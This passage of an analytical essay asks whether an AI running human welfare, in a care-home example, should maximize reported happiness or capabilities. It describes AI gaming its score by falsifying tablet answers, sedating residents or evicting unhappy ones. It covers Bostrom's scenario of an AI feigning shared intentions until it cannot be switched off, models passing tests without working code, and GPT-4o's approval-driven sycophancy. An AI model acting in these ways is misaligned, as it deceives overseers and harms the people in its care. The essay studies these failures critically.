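# Happiness or Capabilities: What Should an AI Responsible for Human Welfare Be Told to Promote?

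## The two targets and the test they must pass

A welfare target is an instruction that defines, for an artificial intelligence (AI) system, what counts as people's lives going well, in a form the system can act on. Two kinds of target dominate the discussion. A hedonic target scores how happy people are, based on what they report, what they show or what the system infers. A capability target scores what people are really able to do and be, whether or not they do it. The underlying disagreement predates the AI question. Since the 1970s the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, and after him the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, have argued that economists who judge a society by its members' satisfaction or incomes are measuring the wrong thing.

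For most of that time the dispute concerned statistics and development policy, but it now also concerns AI. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) observes that modern economies optimize what they measure. An AI that optimized across many areas of life at once could turn a small error in its stated goal into a large distortion. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper with authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that human flourishing should become a technical target for AI, but warns against systems that treat well-being as a single objective to maximize. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) takes inspiration from Sen and defines a mathematical objective that rewards an AI for the range of goals people can attain.

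Suppose an AI runs a care home with 100 residents. It draws up the staff rota, orders the food, books the minibus, controls which doors open for whom, proposes medication changes to the doctor and spends the budget. The owners have to give it a target. They might tell it to raise the average of the ratings that residents enter on a tablet every evening, from 0 to 10, for how happy they were that day. Or they might list things a resident should be able to do, such as going out, choosing when to eat, seeing friends in private and refusing a pill, and tell the AI to raise the number of residents who really can do them, giving more weight to the more important items.

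### Theory, measure, objective

A theory of welfare is an account of what is good for a person in itself. A measure is a number used as a proxy for that good, and an objective is whatever a system acts to increase. A nurse who cares about a patient's health uses a thermometer to learn about it and has no reason to dip the thermometer in cold water. An AI whose objective is a low reading could achieve that by cooling the thermometer, without improving the patient's health.

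Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three groups. Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that pleasant experience outweighs unpleasant experience, and that nothing else is good for a person in itself. Desire theories hold that your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want, even if you never find out. Objective list theories hold that several goods, typically happiness, friendship, knowledge and achievement, benefit a person whatever her attitude to them. If a mother wrongly believes that her son is thriving, she benefits fully from that comfort according to hedonism, but according to a desire theory her wish for him to thrive is still frustrated.

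The correct theory of what is good does not by itself settle what an AI's objective should be. Someone might believe that only happiness is good in itself and still think that telling a powerful system to maximize it would be terrible, because the system would actually maximize a stand-in for happiness. The same person might prefer capabilities as the AI's objective even while regarding them as mere means to happiness.

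### One resident, a bicycle and a wheelchair

Reported happiness is a person's own rating of how she feels or how satisfied she is with her life, and the two can differ. A resident may honestly rate her mood at 2 and her life at 8 in the week of her brother's funeral. An AI that maximizes mood has a reason to keep her away from the funeral, while one that maximizes life satisfaction may not.

Suppose the resident, Ruth, has lost the use of her legs, and somebody gives her a bicycle. The bicycle is a resource. Getting around town would be a functioning, which is something a person does or is, such as taking part in politics or being well fed. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, and the bicycle gives Ruth no such opportunity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* describes nearly the same case, except that the bicycle happens to delight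 its owner, who still has no transport. Her delight is a gain on a hedonic target, even though her mobility, which matters on a capability target, has not changed.

A wheelchair is more useful, but how useful depends on what Sen calls conversion factors, the conditions that determine how much functioning a person gets from a resource. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) divides them into personal, social and environmental factors. For Ruth these might be the strength in her arms, whether staff frown on residents who go out alone, and whether the pavement has ramps. Sen used a similar case in a 1979 lecture to argue against judging how well off people are by their resources. A wheelchair user with the same income as her neighbour can reach fewer places with it, and she has already spent part of it on the chair.

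Ruth's capability set is the set of all the combinations of functionings she could achieve, from which she chooses one. It is made up of combinations because some options exclude others. She may be able to attend physiotherapy or have lunch with her sister, but not both, because both happen on Tuesdays at noon. The set also includes the options she turns down. Two people may be equally undernourished while one is fasting and the other starving, and Sen thinks any decent evaluation should take into account that the person who is fasting could eat.

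Measuring capability takes more than counting options. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the option of buying a tenth brand of washing powder with that of voting, and reports Sen's view that wiping out malaria in a district enlarges its people's capability even though it does not increase the number of their options. Somebody must decide which functionings matter and how much. Happiness can be one of them, since Sen counts feeling happy as a functioning, though he denies that it is the only one that matters.

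### High scores and bad outcomes

A degenerate optimum is an outcome that scores very high on a target although the people who set the target would reject it. An AI can reach one in four ways, all of which are possible in the care home. It can tamper with the measurement, for instance by entering the residents' evening answers on the tablets itself. It can alter the person, for instance with a stronger sedative that makes residents give more contented answers. Wireheading, which means producing the pleasure or the reward signal directly, is the extreme case. It can provide something that raises the score but has no real value, such as forty flavours of one yoghurt where the score counts choices at dinner. And it can change who is counted. If ten residents answer 3 every evening and the other ninety answer 8, moving those ten to another home raises the average from 7.5 to 8 without making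 anyone better off.

A weak system may never find these outcomes, or may lack the resources to bring them about, so a target's record in a weak system is poor evidence of how it will perform in a strong one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a version of this point. An agent that maximizes a stand-in for the true goal causes catastrophe once it is capable enough, unless its designers have specified the stand-in with an astronomical amount of information. If they restrict the agent's capabilities enough, a suitable stand-in can still leave people better off than they are today.

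Whether pushing the score higher helps or harms depends on how badly the score can go wrong in extreme cases. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), named after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, examines how often the gap between the score and the true goal is very large. As very large gaps become more common relative to very large real gains, pushing the score higher becomes useless and then harmful. In an ordinary care home, the evening answers might be off by a point or two, but a drug can make a resident answer 10 on a day their family would not call good at all.

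### What happens to whatever the score omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem that applies even when nobody cheats. A person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so at the limit of what is feasible, more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives an agent a score to maximize that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. If the agent settles on a final state, every ignored attribute will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a scored attribute, and raise its score, so it would not yet have settled.

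An ignored attribute may do no harm at its minimum if that minimum is tolerable, so the main theorem adds two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable (formally, the feasible states above any given level of utility form a compact set). Diminishing returns in every attribute, plus some technical assumptions, are enough to guarantee this. Second, at least one ignored attribute must be able to fall far enough. For any given level of welfare, if the attribute can fall low enough, an agent that keeps maximizing a fixed, incomplete score eventually drives the person's welfare below that level. This holds regardless of which attributes the designers picked or which algorithm the agent runs.

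Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content, in which four attributes matter equally and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The same arithmetic fits the care home, where the four attributes could be mood, comfort, friendship and freedom of movement, and the owners might score only mood and comfort.

| Stage | Mood and comfort, each | Friendship and freedom, each | Score | Total welfare |
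|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Limit, ignored goods can fall to 0 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Limit, ignored goods cannot fall below 4 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 11.7 | 19.7 |

Owners who inspect the home partway through are right to be pleased, because welfare has risen along with the score. Welfare then falls while the score keeps rising, so the owners can't detect the decline from the score alone. The last row shows how much the second condition matters. If the law sets a minimum for friendship and freedom, the AI can maximize its incomplete score and still leave the residents better off than they were at the start.

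It is debatable how much of this applies to real institutions, and the NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) records a similar concern about current real-world settings. For welfare, the doubtful assumption is that the attributes only compete. Friendship takes up staff time that could have gone into cheering people up, but it also cheers them up. A defender of the hedonic target can argue that an AI told to maximize happiness will look after friendship, health and freedom because happiness depends on them. That reply is good as long as friendship is the most efficient way to produce happiness. Once the AI finds a more efficient way, it again has a reason to take resources away from friendship.

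Hedonists give a bolder answer. They say that only happiness matters in itself, so a happiness score omits nothing. But even if only happiness matters, the owners have only the answers residents give on the evening tablet, so their target omits any difference between a resident's answer and her actual experience.

The capability target also leaves things out. If Ruth can see friends but never does, she still gets the full score for friendship, and her loneliness is not counted unless somebody has added it to the score. Adding more items does not guarantee a good result, because *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds a condition under which even a score that depends on every attribute can be catastrophic. There is also a practical limit on how much anyone can check. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) derives the result that an AI will neglect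 whatever is not evaluated. Its five assumptions include that evaluation and resources are finite and that quality has many dimensions. It also argues that the share of an AI's conduct that is evaluated shrinks towards zero as the AI gains more tools, and an AI that controls the door locks, the pharmacy orders and the minibus has many tools.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies that would suit either target. The agent can keep the ignored attributes unchanged, which is hard when nobody has a complete list of them, or the person can revise the score at regular intervals. In their model, revision works if the agent wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not obstruct the revisions.

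### Are options safer to maximize?

Ryan Briggs, a social scientist who works on international development, has argued that the capability target has a built-in advantage here. He asks what would happen if people managed to train a godlike AI that really maximized the target they chose.

1. Such an AI would push whatever it maximizes to an extreme.
2. The extreme of happiness is a condition that the AI can produce in people directly, with a drug drip or something equivalent.
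3. People do not want to end up in that condition, because they care about much besides happiness.
4. The extreme of capability is a very large and valuable set of options, and having an option does not force anyone to take it.
5. People want very different things, and each knows more about what she wants than an outside optimizer does.
6. So an AI that maximizes capabilities, weighted by how much people value them, is much safer than one that maximizes happiness.

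Briggs supports the third premise with his own experience. He usually rates his happiness at 7 or 8 out of 10, is not trying to raise it, and would worry about his mental state if it stayed at 10. He had children while expecting them to make him less happy, and does not regret it. He adds that many religious people would say they are not trying to maximize their own happiness. His argument is only about which goal is better. He does not address whether engineers could get an AI to adopt that goal, or claim to solve the alignment problem.

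The care home example shows why the argument is appealing. Under the hedonic target, the AI puts Ruth on the drip. Under the capability target, it can at most offer her the drip as one option among others, and she can refuse. But the fourth premise is about the options people really have, whereas the AI will be working from a record of them. The premise also assumes that Ruth will still be able to weigh her options and refuse, whatever the AI does to give her more of them.

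A staff member of the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effect on reported well-being, rejected the second premise. He replied that the drip was speculation and that he would be very surprised if an AI that maximized happiness put people into a situation they perceived as a nightmare. He is right about perception, but the objection is weaker than it seems because a person on a perfect drip perceives nothing wrong. Briggs is judging the drip from outside, before anyone is on it, while his critic is judging it from inside. Which standpoint has authority depends on what welfare is, and predictions about AI can't settle that. The critic's second objection to the premise is stronger. He thought Briggs was confusing momentary feeling with satisfaction with one's life, and that parents may sensibly give up some pleasant feeling for more life satisfaction.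 A target based on life satisfaction would at least not reward the drip merely for how it feels.

He also thought the capability approach paternalistic in practice, because someone has to decide which capabilities come first, and he preferred to let people's reported well-being settle that. Briggs answered that giving people options leaves the decision with them, whereas maximizing any one functioning, including happiness, takes it away. This is persuasive about the options but less so about the weights, because the argument concerns *value-weighted* capabilities. The AI therefore needs to know how much people value each combination of functionings, which, according to the fifth premise, an outside optimizer is badly placed to know. Briggs suggests that small communities work out their own priorities, as Sen proposes, or that researchers survey people, which would make self-reports central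 to the target again.

A reader later made a more fundamental objection than any of these replies, pointing out that the capability approach says to compare people's capabilities when asking how well off they are, but does not tell anyone to maximize them. Briggs agreed, and said that he had mixed Sen's approach with the habit of maximizing from effective altruism, the movement he was writing for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the reader's point, explaining that someone who adopts the approach may favour equal capabilities, priority for the worst off, or enough for everyone. Nussbaum asks governments to bring every citizen up to a threshold on each of ten central capabilities, and leaves open what justice requires beyond that threshold.

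The owners of the care home would therefore be adding the word "maximize" themselves. They could instead tell the AI to make sure that every resident can get outdoors each day, or to bring every evening answer up to 7, and then to stop. Since either target can have a stopping point, the correction favours neither. A stopping point also leaves the four routes open. A mild sedative may be the easiest way to get a 7, and falsifying the door log may be the easiest way to show that everyone could have gone out.

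## What maximizing happiness would reward

In the care home, a resident's circumstances, such as the food, the company and the pain in her hip, produce a feeling. That feeling leads to the answer she gives each evening, and the AI combines the residents' answers into a score.

circumstances → feeling → report → score

The owners told the AI to raise the score. They hope it will do so by improving circumstances, at the start of the chain, but it can work on any link. It will favour whichever link yields the most points for the least money, and circumstances are the most expensive to improve. An extra carer costs a salary every year and might raise the average by a few tenths of a point.

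Changing how residents report their feelings is much easier. The AI can have a carer sit beside Ruth while she fills in the tablet. It can send the doctor to review the pills of anyone who answers below 5, until residents learn that they can avoid a review by answering 8. It can also raise scores without pressuring anyone. If the screen describes a 10 as "the best day I can imagine" and the AI changes this to "a day with nothing seriously wrong", residents who feel exactly as they did yesterday will pick higher numbers. If everyone moves up two points, editing that one sentence raises the average from 6.5 to 8.5. Survey researchers worry about such shifts in how people use a scale even when no AI causes them.

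The AI can also change how circumstances turn into feelings. Ruth is disappointed when a seaside trip falls through, so the AI can stop mentioning trips until the minibus is at the door, or never mention the seaside at all. If her mood depends on the gap between what she expected and what she got, lowering the expectation closes the gap just as well as improving the trip. Drugs and electrodes can produce the feeling whatever the circumstances are. Once a drug keeps Ruth's score at 10 regardless of what happens to her, a better lunch or a visit from her sister adds nothing to it. By Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument, the AI then has a reason to take money away from lunches and visits.

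A careful interviewer might find out that Ruth feels no better after giving a coached answer. But the drug does make her feel better, so the interviewer would only confirm the score.

### Who is in the average

An average score also rewards the AI for moving unhappy residents to another home, because their answers then drop out of the score. If the 100 residents average 6.5 and ten of them answer 2 every evening, moving those ten out raises the average to 7.0.

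The owners could tell the AI to raise the total instead. Moving the ten residents out would then lower the total by 20 points, so the AI would keep them. But every newcomer who answers above 0 would raise the total.

| What the AI does | Residents | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 6.5 | 650 |
| Moves out ten people who answer 2 | 90 | 7.0 | 630 |
| Doubles the residents on the same budget, and everyone answers 4 | 200 | 4.0 | 800 |

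Maximizing the total protects the ten unhappy residents only because the scale has no negative numbers. Suppose the owners decide that 5 is neutral, so that an answer of 2 counts as −3. The starting total is then 150, and moving the ten out raises it to 180. The crowded home, where everyone answers 4, has a total of −200. Setting the neutral point at 5 therefore stops the AI from crowding people in, but again gives it a reason to evict the unhappy residents.

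A care home can avoid both problems by fixing the list of names on the first day and counting those people wherever they go, as long as it keeps residents on the list after they die. This works much less well for an AI responsible for a country over fifty years, because many of the people it affects will not have been born when it starts, and its decisions will influence how many are born.

### The scenarios of 2012 and 2014

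In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine a "Golem Genie" that enforces whatever moral theory you give it throughout the universe. It can use methods no human would expect, and it acts only on the exact specification. If you give it hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much pleasure as possible, it turns all available resources into copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience. The result is like the crowded care home on a larger scale, except that no people remain.

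Defining happiness more narrowly doesn't help much. If the target is pleasure in human brains, Muehlhauser and Helm suggest, the AI could rebuild those brains to get the most pleasure from one experience that is easy to supply, such as lying motionless on the ground. They liken a related outcome to plugging everyone into Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that supplies any experience they like. An AI told to minimize suffering would have a reason to kill everyone painlessly.

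The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls degenerate optima of this kind "perverse instantiation". In a summary of Bostrom's argument written for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, John Danaher describes an AI that intervenes earlier in the causal chain each time programmers patch its goal. They tell it to make people smile, and it paralyses their faces into a permanent grin. When they forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If they ask for happiness instead of smiles, it puts electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

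An excerpt from Bostrom's book, published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (2014), describes how an AI meant to make its sponsor happy could change as it becomes more capable. At first it gives helpful answers, acts charming and earns money, because it has no other way to please him. The sponsor grows more satisfied as the AI improves, until it becomes clever enough to think of using electrodes. It may hide that idea until it is strong enough to get away with it. In another of Bostrom's examples, from Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, the AI fills vats with trillions of human dopamine circuits and keeps them dosed with bliss-inducing chemicals.

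These thought experiments show what a hedonic target would favour if a powerful system maximized it, but they are not evidence of how likely anyone is to build such a system. They assume that happiness can be manufactured in the brain. That assumption can be tested, and some popular versions of it are wrong about how the brain works.

### What the electrodes produced

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work to send electric current into certain parts of their own brains. A rat stepped on a pedal about 25 times in the first hour if it did nothing, and 200 times or more if it delivered current. Olds soon wrote of "pleasure centers in the brain", and described hungry rats that ignored food to keep stimulating themselves.

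The most notorious human case came from Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University who put electrodes into the brain of a 24-year-old man, "patient B-19", as part of an attempt to change his sexual orientation. According to Heath's figures, quoted in Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, the man used a button to stimulate one region 1,200 times in three hours, and 1,500 times on another occasion. He protested whenever the staff took the button away. Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, reported that stimulation had produced pleasure and euphoria. Their report is open to doubt because the descriptions of pleasure are mostly Heath's rather than the patient's, and the neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without proper controls and reading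 what he wanted into the data.

Even with better controls, pressing a button 1,500 times would show only that someone wanted the current, and he could want it intensely without enjoying it. Valenstein and Kent Berridge found such a split in rats in 1991. Current to the hypothalamus made the animals eat at least four times as much as usual, yet their faces showed no more liking for a sweet taste and, if anything, more disgust. Dopamine seems to work in a similar way in people. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a drug that sharply raises dopamine levels does not raise ordinary people's ratings of pleasure. The size of the dopamine surge from an addictive drug tracks how much more of the drug people want, but is a poor guide to how much they like it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* argues that the gap between wanting and liking grows as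 an addiction develops.

In 2008, doctors in Germany stimulated the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, in depressed patients and saw no signs of pleasure. The patients usually could not tell whether the current was on. One patient remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen the cathedral, and he went to see it the day after his operation.

On this evidence, a dopamine drip would be a poor way to maximize pleasure, because it might leave people craving things they do not enjoy. But other interventions do seem to produce pleasure. Opioid drugs injected into spots of about a cubic millimetre in a rat's brain can double its facial signs of liking sugar. *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures* describes a 23-year-old woman who felt a "very pleasant funny sensation of floating" when doctors stimulated her insula, a fold of the cortex. In *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked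 by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation*, a patient laughed during stimulation of his amygdala and said he could do this all day.

Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, by the science writer Lone Frank, describes a 33-year-old patient at a hospital in Tübingen who had severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. He had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him each time to rate his well-being and his anxiety from 1 to 10. At 1 volt his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 2 volts they were 3 and 6. At 4 volts he reported a 10 for happiness and no anxiety, and he smiled broadly. At 5 volts he found the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

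These cases involve a handful of ill people whom doctors watched for a short time, and none shows that a current can keep anyone at 10 for years. They do make it hard to claim that electrodes produce only wanting. They also suggest a risk in inferring happiness from what people ask for again, since an AI that did so would have taken each of B-19's 1,500 presses as proof of success.

### Cheating the measure and meeting it

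People may object to an outcome with a perfect happiness score because they think the AI cheated the measure, as it does when it coaches answers or mistakes craving for pleasure. If so, better measurement might help. The owners could hire an independent interviewer, compare the evening answers with how residents behave during the day, or look for signs of liking in the brain. A capable AI may get around any one of these checks, but the owners would know what they are trying to detect.

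They may instead be saying that the result is bad even though the AI met the measure. The resident really does feel wonderful, but they would not want this life for her or for themselves. Better measurement can't answer this objection, because a perfect instrument would also read 10.

Synofzik's patient comes close to this situation. He and Synofzik had settled on 3 volts, which gave him roughly normal levels of happiness and anxiety. The next day he asked for a higher setting because he felt he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, telling him that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that good events should be able to register as good. Synofzik and his co-authors later wrote that raising happiness in this way is not necessarily unethical, but that evidence that it benefits people is lacking, given its costs. A hedonist could have refused for the same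 reasons, since they concern whether the treatment would work over the long run. To isolate the deeper objection, we have to assume a happiness level of 10 that lasts, with no anxiety at the next higher setting and no harm to anyone else.

A case that doctors described in 1986 needs the same care. A woman had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve pain. She found the sensation erotic and spent whole days stimulating herself, until she had a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. For two years she ignored her husband, her children and her own hygiene. Most people would say that her life was going badly. A hedonist can agree, and point to her heart trouble and her family's distress. The case is difficult for the hedonist only if the AI treats her heart trouble and makes her family just as blissful, because those harms are then gone.

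A consistent hedonist would say that the outcome with the electrodes is good. If pleasant experience is all that makes a life go well, people with the best possible experience have the best possible lives, and we are revolted because we look at them from outside. She can avoid welcoming a universe of tiny minds by holding that the aim is to make people happy, not to make more happy beings, but she has no similar way to reject the electrodes.

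A hedonist could cite her own uncertainty as a reason to refuse the electrodes. Suppose an ordinary good life is worth 7 according to both hedonism and a rival theory, while life on the electrodes is worth 10 according to hedonism and 0 according to the rival. If she weighs each theory by her confidence in it, she should choose the electrodes only if she is more than 70% sure of hedonism. But this protects her only if the greatest possible pleasure is not worth much more than an ordinary good life. If the AI could create experiences worth 1,000 according to hedonism, any confidence above 0.7% would be enough, and a powerful optimizer would be good at creating such experiences.

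A better reason for her to hold back is that people on the electrodes will not ask to come off, so a mistake would be permanent. Waiting would forgo only the extra pleasure in the meantime. This justifies delay, perhaps a very long one, but an AI that maximizes happiness would count every year of it as a loss.

### Would an intelligent system know better?

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that all such scenarios are incoherent because they require an AI that is too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet concludes that being kind to people could mean violently forcing something on them. He says we would question the sanity of a person who proposed rewiring everyone to be happiest in a jar, and he sees no reason to call a machine superintelligent for proposing the same. In 2006, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard made a similar objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky's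 scenario in which an AI trained to recognize smiles fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard objected that this AI would be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

Loosemore traces the mistake to an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. The AI reaches a conclusion, its builders protest that something has clearly gone wrong, and it cannot consider that its reasoning may be at fault. Loosemore argues that an intelligent system would know that its abstract concepts have blurred edges, that its probabilities may be off, and that it has to cut its searches short. The scenario works only if the machine replies "I don't care" when the programmers object to the drip. He thinks only one kind of design suggests such behavior, a logical machine that stores its goal as an explicit statement and maximizes a number.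 The alternative he describes is a system in which a great many simple elements settle together under many weak constraints, so that context shapes every decision. He says there are no working examples of the logical design at human level, while about seven billion humans are examples of the alternative.

Bostrom replies, in a passage that IEET quotes, that the AI may understand perfectly well that we didn't mean electrodes. But its final goal is to make us happy, so it cares about what we meant only as a means to that goal. It may even study our intentions so it can pretend to share them until nobody can switch it off.

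The reply exposes a gap in Loosemore's argument. All the errors he lists are errors of belief, and the drip plan need not contain any. An AI can accept that it might be wrong about any fact and still be right that the drip produces the most of whatever it aims to maximize. It learns nothing new from the programmers' protest, because it already knew what they wanted. But Loosemore has a strong case if the AI's goal is whatever the word "happiness" in the instruction refers to. The AI could then be mistaken about its goal, and a protest from the people who wrote the instruction would be excellent evidence that it was.

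Their disagreement about safeguards involves a similar ambiguity. Yudkowsky considered code that would compare the AI's goal with what the programmers intended, and warned that an AI told to maximize the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why it would do so before checking with them, since the safeguard was meant to make it check first. His objection holds if the check is a rule the AI must obey before it acts, but not if the programmers' approval is one more quantity for it to increase, in which case Yudkowsky is right.

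In 2014 there was a practical reason to expect an AI's goal to differ from its understanding of happiness. Bostrom (2014) points out in *Superintelligence* that programming languages have no term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it, ultimately in mathematical operators and memory addresses. Any such definition would be crude, and the AI would keep pursuing it however much it learned later. Some readers doubted this even then. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post about the book, said that an AI unable to grasp "without killing people" could hardly be relied on to grasp "make 10 paperclips".

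Language models have since shown that the doubters were largely right about that part of the argument. They learn what happiness means from the way people write about it. In 2026 the owners of the care home can type their instruction in ordinary English, and if they ask, the system can reply that they surely do not want everyone sedated. Its knowledge is spread over a huge number of numerical weights, which makes it more like Loosemore's alternative than his logical machine.

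But developers also train these models to score well on various measures, so training can bring back the crude target that worried Bostrom. Models trained this way have learned to pass automated tests without writing code that works, even when they could identify working code as the programmer's goal. The owners can also recreate the problem without any training, by telling a system that understands them perfectly to raise the evening average and judging it on nothing else. The disagreement is now mostly about whether a system's understanding of what people want governs what it does.

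Even if it does, Loosemore's argument defends the AI but not the hedonic target. An AI that is told to "make the residents happy", realizes that the owners would never accept the drip, and books the minibus instead is pursuing happiness by means the owners would accept, which is a different and richer target. If the owners were convinced hedonists who meant only happiness, the same faithful AI would order the electrodes.

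## What happens when AI systems are trained on user approval

The drip and the electrodes are thought experiments, but companies already train chatbots partly on user approval, a crude stand-in for what is good for people. Approval here means a user's immediate rating of an answer. This training provides real evidence of what happens when a system pursues a stand-in, but approval differs from happiness in ways that limit how far the evidence applies to an AI told to promote happiness.

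### How ratings shape an assistant

Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict how a text continues, and they train it to imitate good answers. They then use reinforcement learning. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the model writes answers to a prompt, developers score them with reward signals, and they update the model to make the higher-scoring answers more likely.

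Part of the score comes from people's preferences. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they like better. No company can afford a rater for every answer in training, so developers use these choices to train a second system, the preference model, to predict which answer a person would choose. In the usual design it gives each answer a score, *s*, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

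P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

When a preference model gives two answers equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will prefer answer A is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is about 73%. Developers then train the assistant to write answers that the preference model scores highly. They can also turn users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks into a reward signal.

Besides user approval, OpenAI rewards answers that are correct, that are safe, or that follow its written rules. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now often train on synthetic data based on such rules too, though human feedback still plays a central role. The chatbots discussed here therefore don't purely maximize approval, and one that did would probably behave worse.

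Suppose Ruth hangs up on her sister during a quarrel and asks the care home's chatbot whether she was right to. It tells her she was, and she presses thumbs-up. Her thumbs-up rates the answer, while her entry on the evening tablet is about her day and may not change at all. Her welfare depends partly on whether her sister still comes to lunch on Tuesdays, which she will find out over the next few weeks. The answer could also affect the welfare of her sister, who has no way to rate it.

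Approval can also be high when an answer makes someone miserable. A resident who learns from the chatbot that a mole needs urgent attention may rate the answer highly even though the news upsets them. So approval doesn't measure happiness, even in the moment. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training on approval works well when the user can judge success at once, as when checking whether code runs. It works less well for relationships and hard decisions, where the answer people want to hear is often not the one that serves them best.

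### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Before the launch, automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users generally produced good results. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they are right. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and decided to launch the update.

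OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT‑4o on Friday, April 25, 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in response, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

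OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Because several things changed at once, nobody can tell from this episode how much user feedback contributed. The decision to launch is clearer evidence of the problem, because OpenAI used approval both in the reward and in the test that should have caught mistakes in the reward. If users like being flattered, both will favor flattery, so the test couldn't expose the problem. Approval was still of some use, since user feedback was among the signals OpenAI watched over the weekend when it changed its mind.

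### Flattery and quarrels

OpenAI's account doesn't measure whether the update left anyone worse off. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested some of flattery's effects on people. They first measured how common it is, using 11,587 prompts and 11 models from several companies, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Two thousand of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models still sided with the poster in 51% of them.

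The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

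People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior. Yet they rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and rated themselves 13% more likely to come back with similar questions.

In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of the Reddit quarrels and read a single reply. The effect on how right they felt was larger, a rise of 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other. They also wrote to the other person in the quarrel, and 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not protect them from its influence.

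Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, we can be confident that the chatbot's stance caused both the higher approval and the lower willingness to make up. It's harder to say how much each version changed people's responses, because the experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, since people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Part of the gap may come from the critical version making people more contrite than they would otherwise have been. In the live chats, nobody had established who was right in the original conflict, and a person who was wronged does not obviously benefit from being talked into an apology. The "dependence" in the title refers to what people said, right after one conversation, about using the chatbot again. Cheng and colleagues did not follow anyone's friendships or happiness afterwards.

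### Which conversations users approve of

Sharma and colleagues looked at what happens outside the laboratory. They analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models classify and summarize the conversations. They were looking for situational disempowerment, which they define as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgments that are not authentically one's own, or acting against one's own values. A transcript rarely reveals what somebody really values, so they mostly rated a conversation's *potential* to disempower, in three forms:

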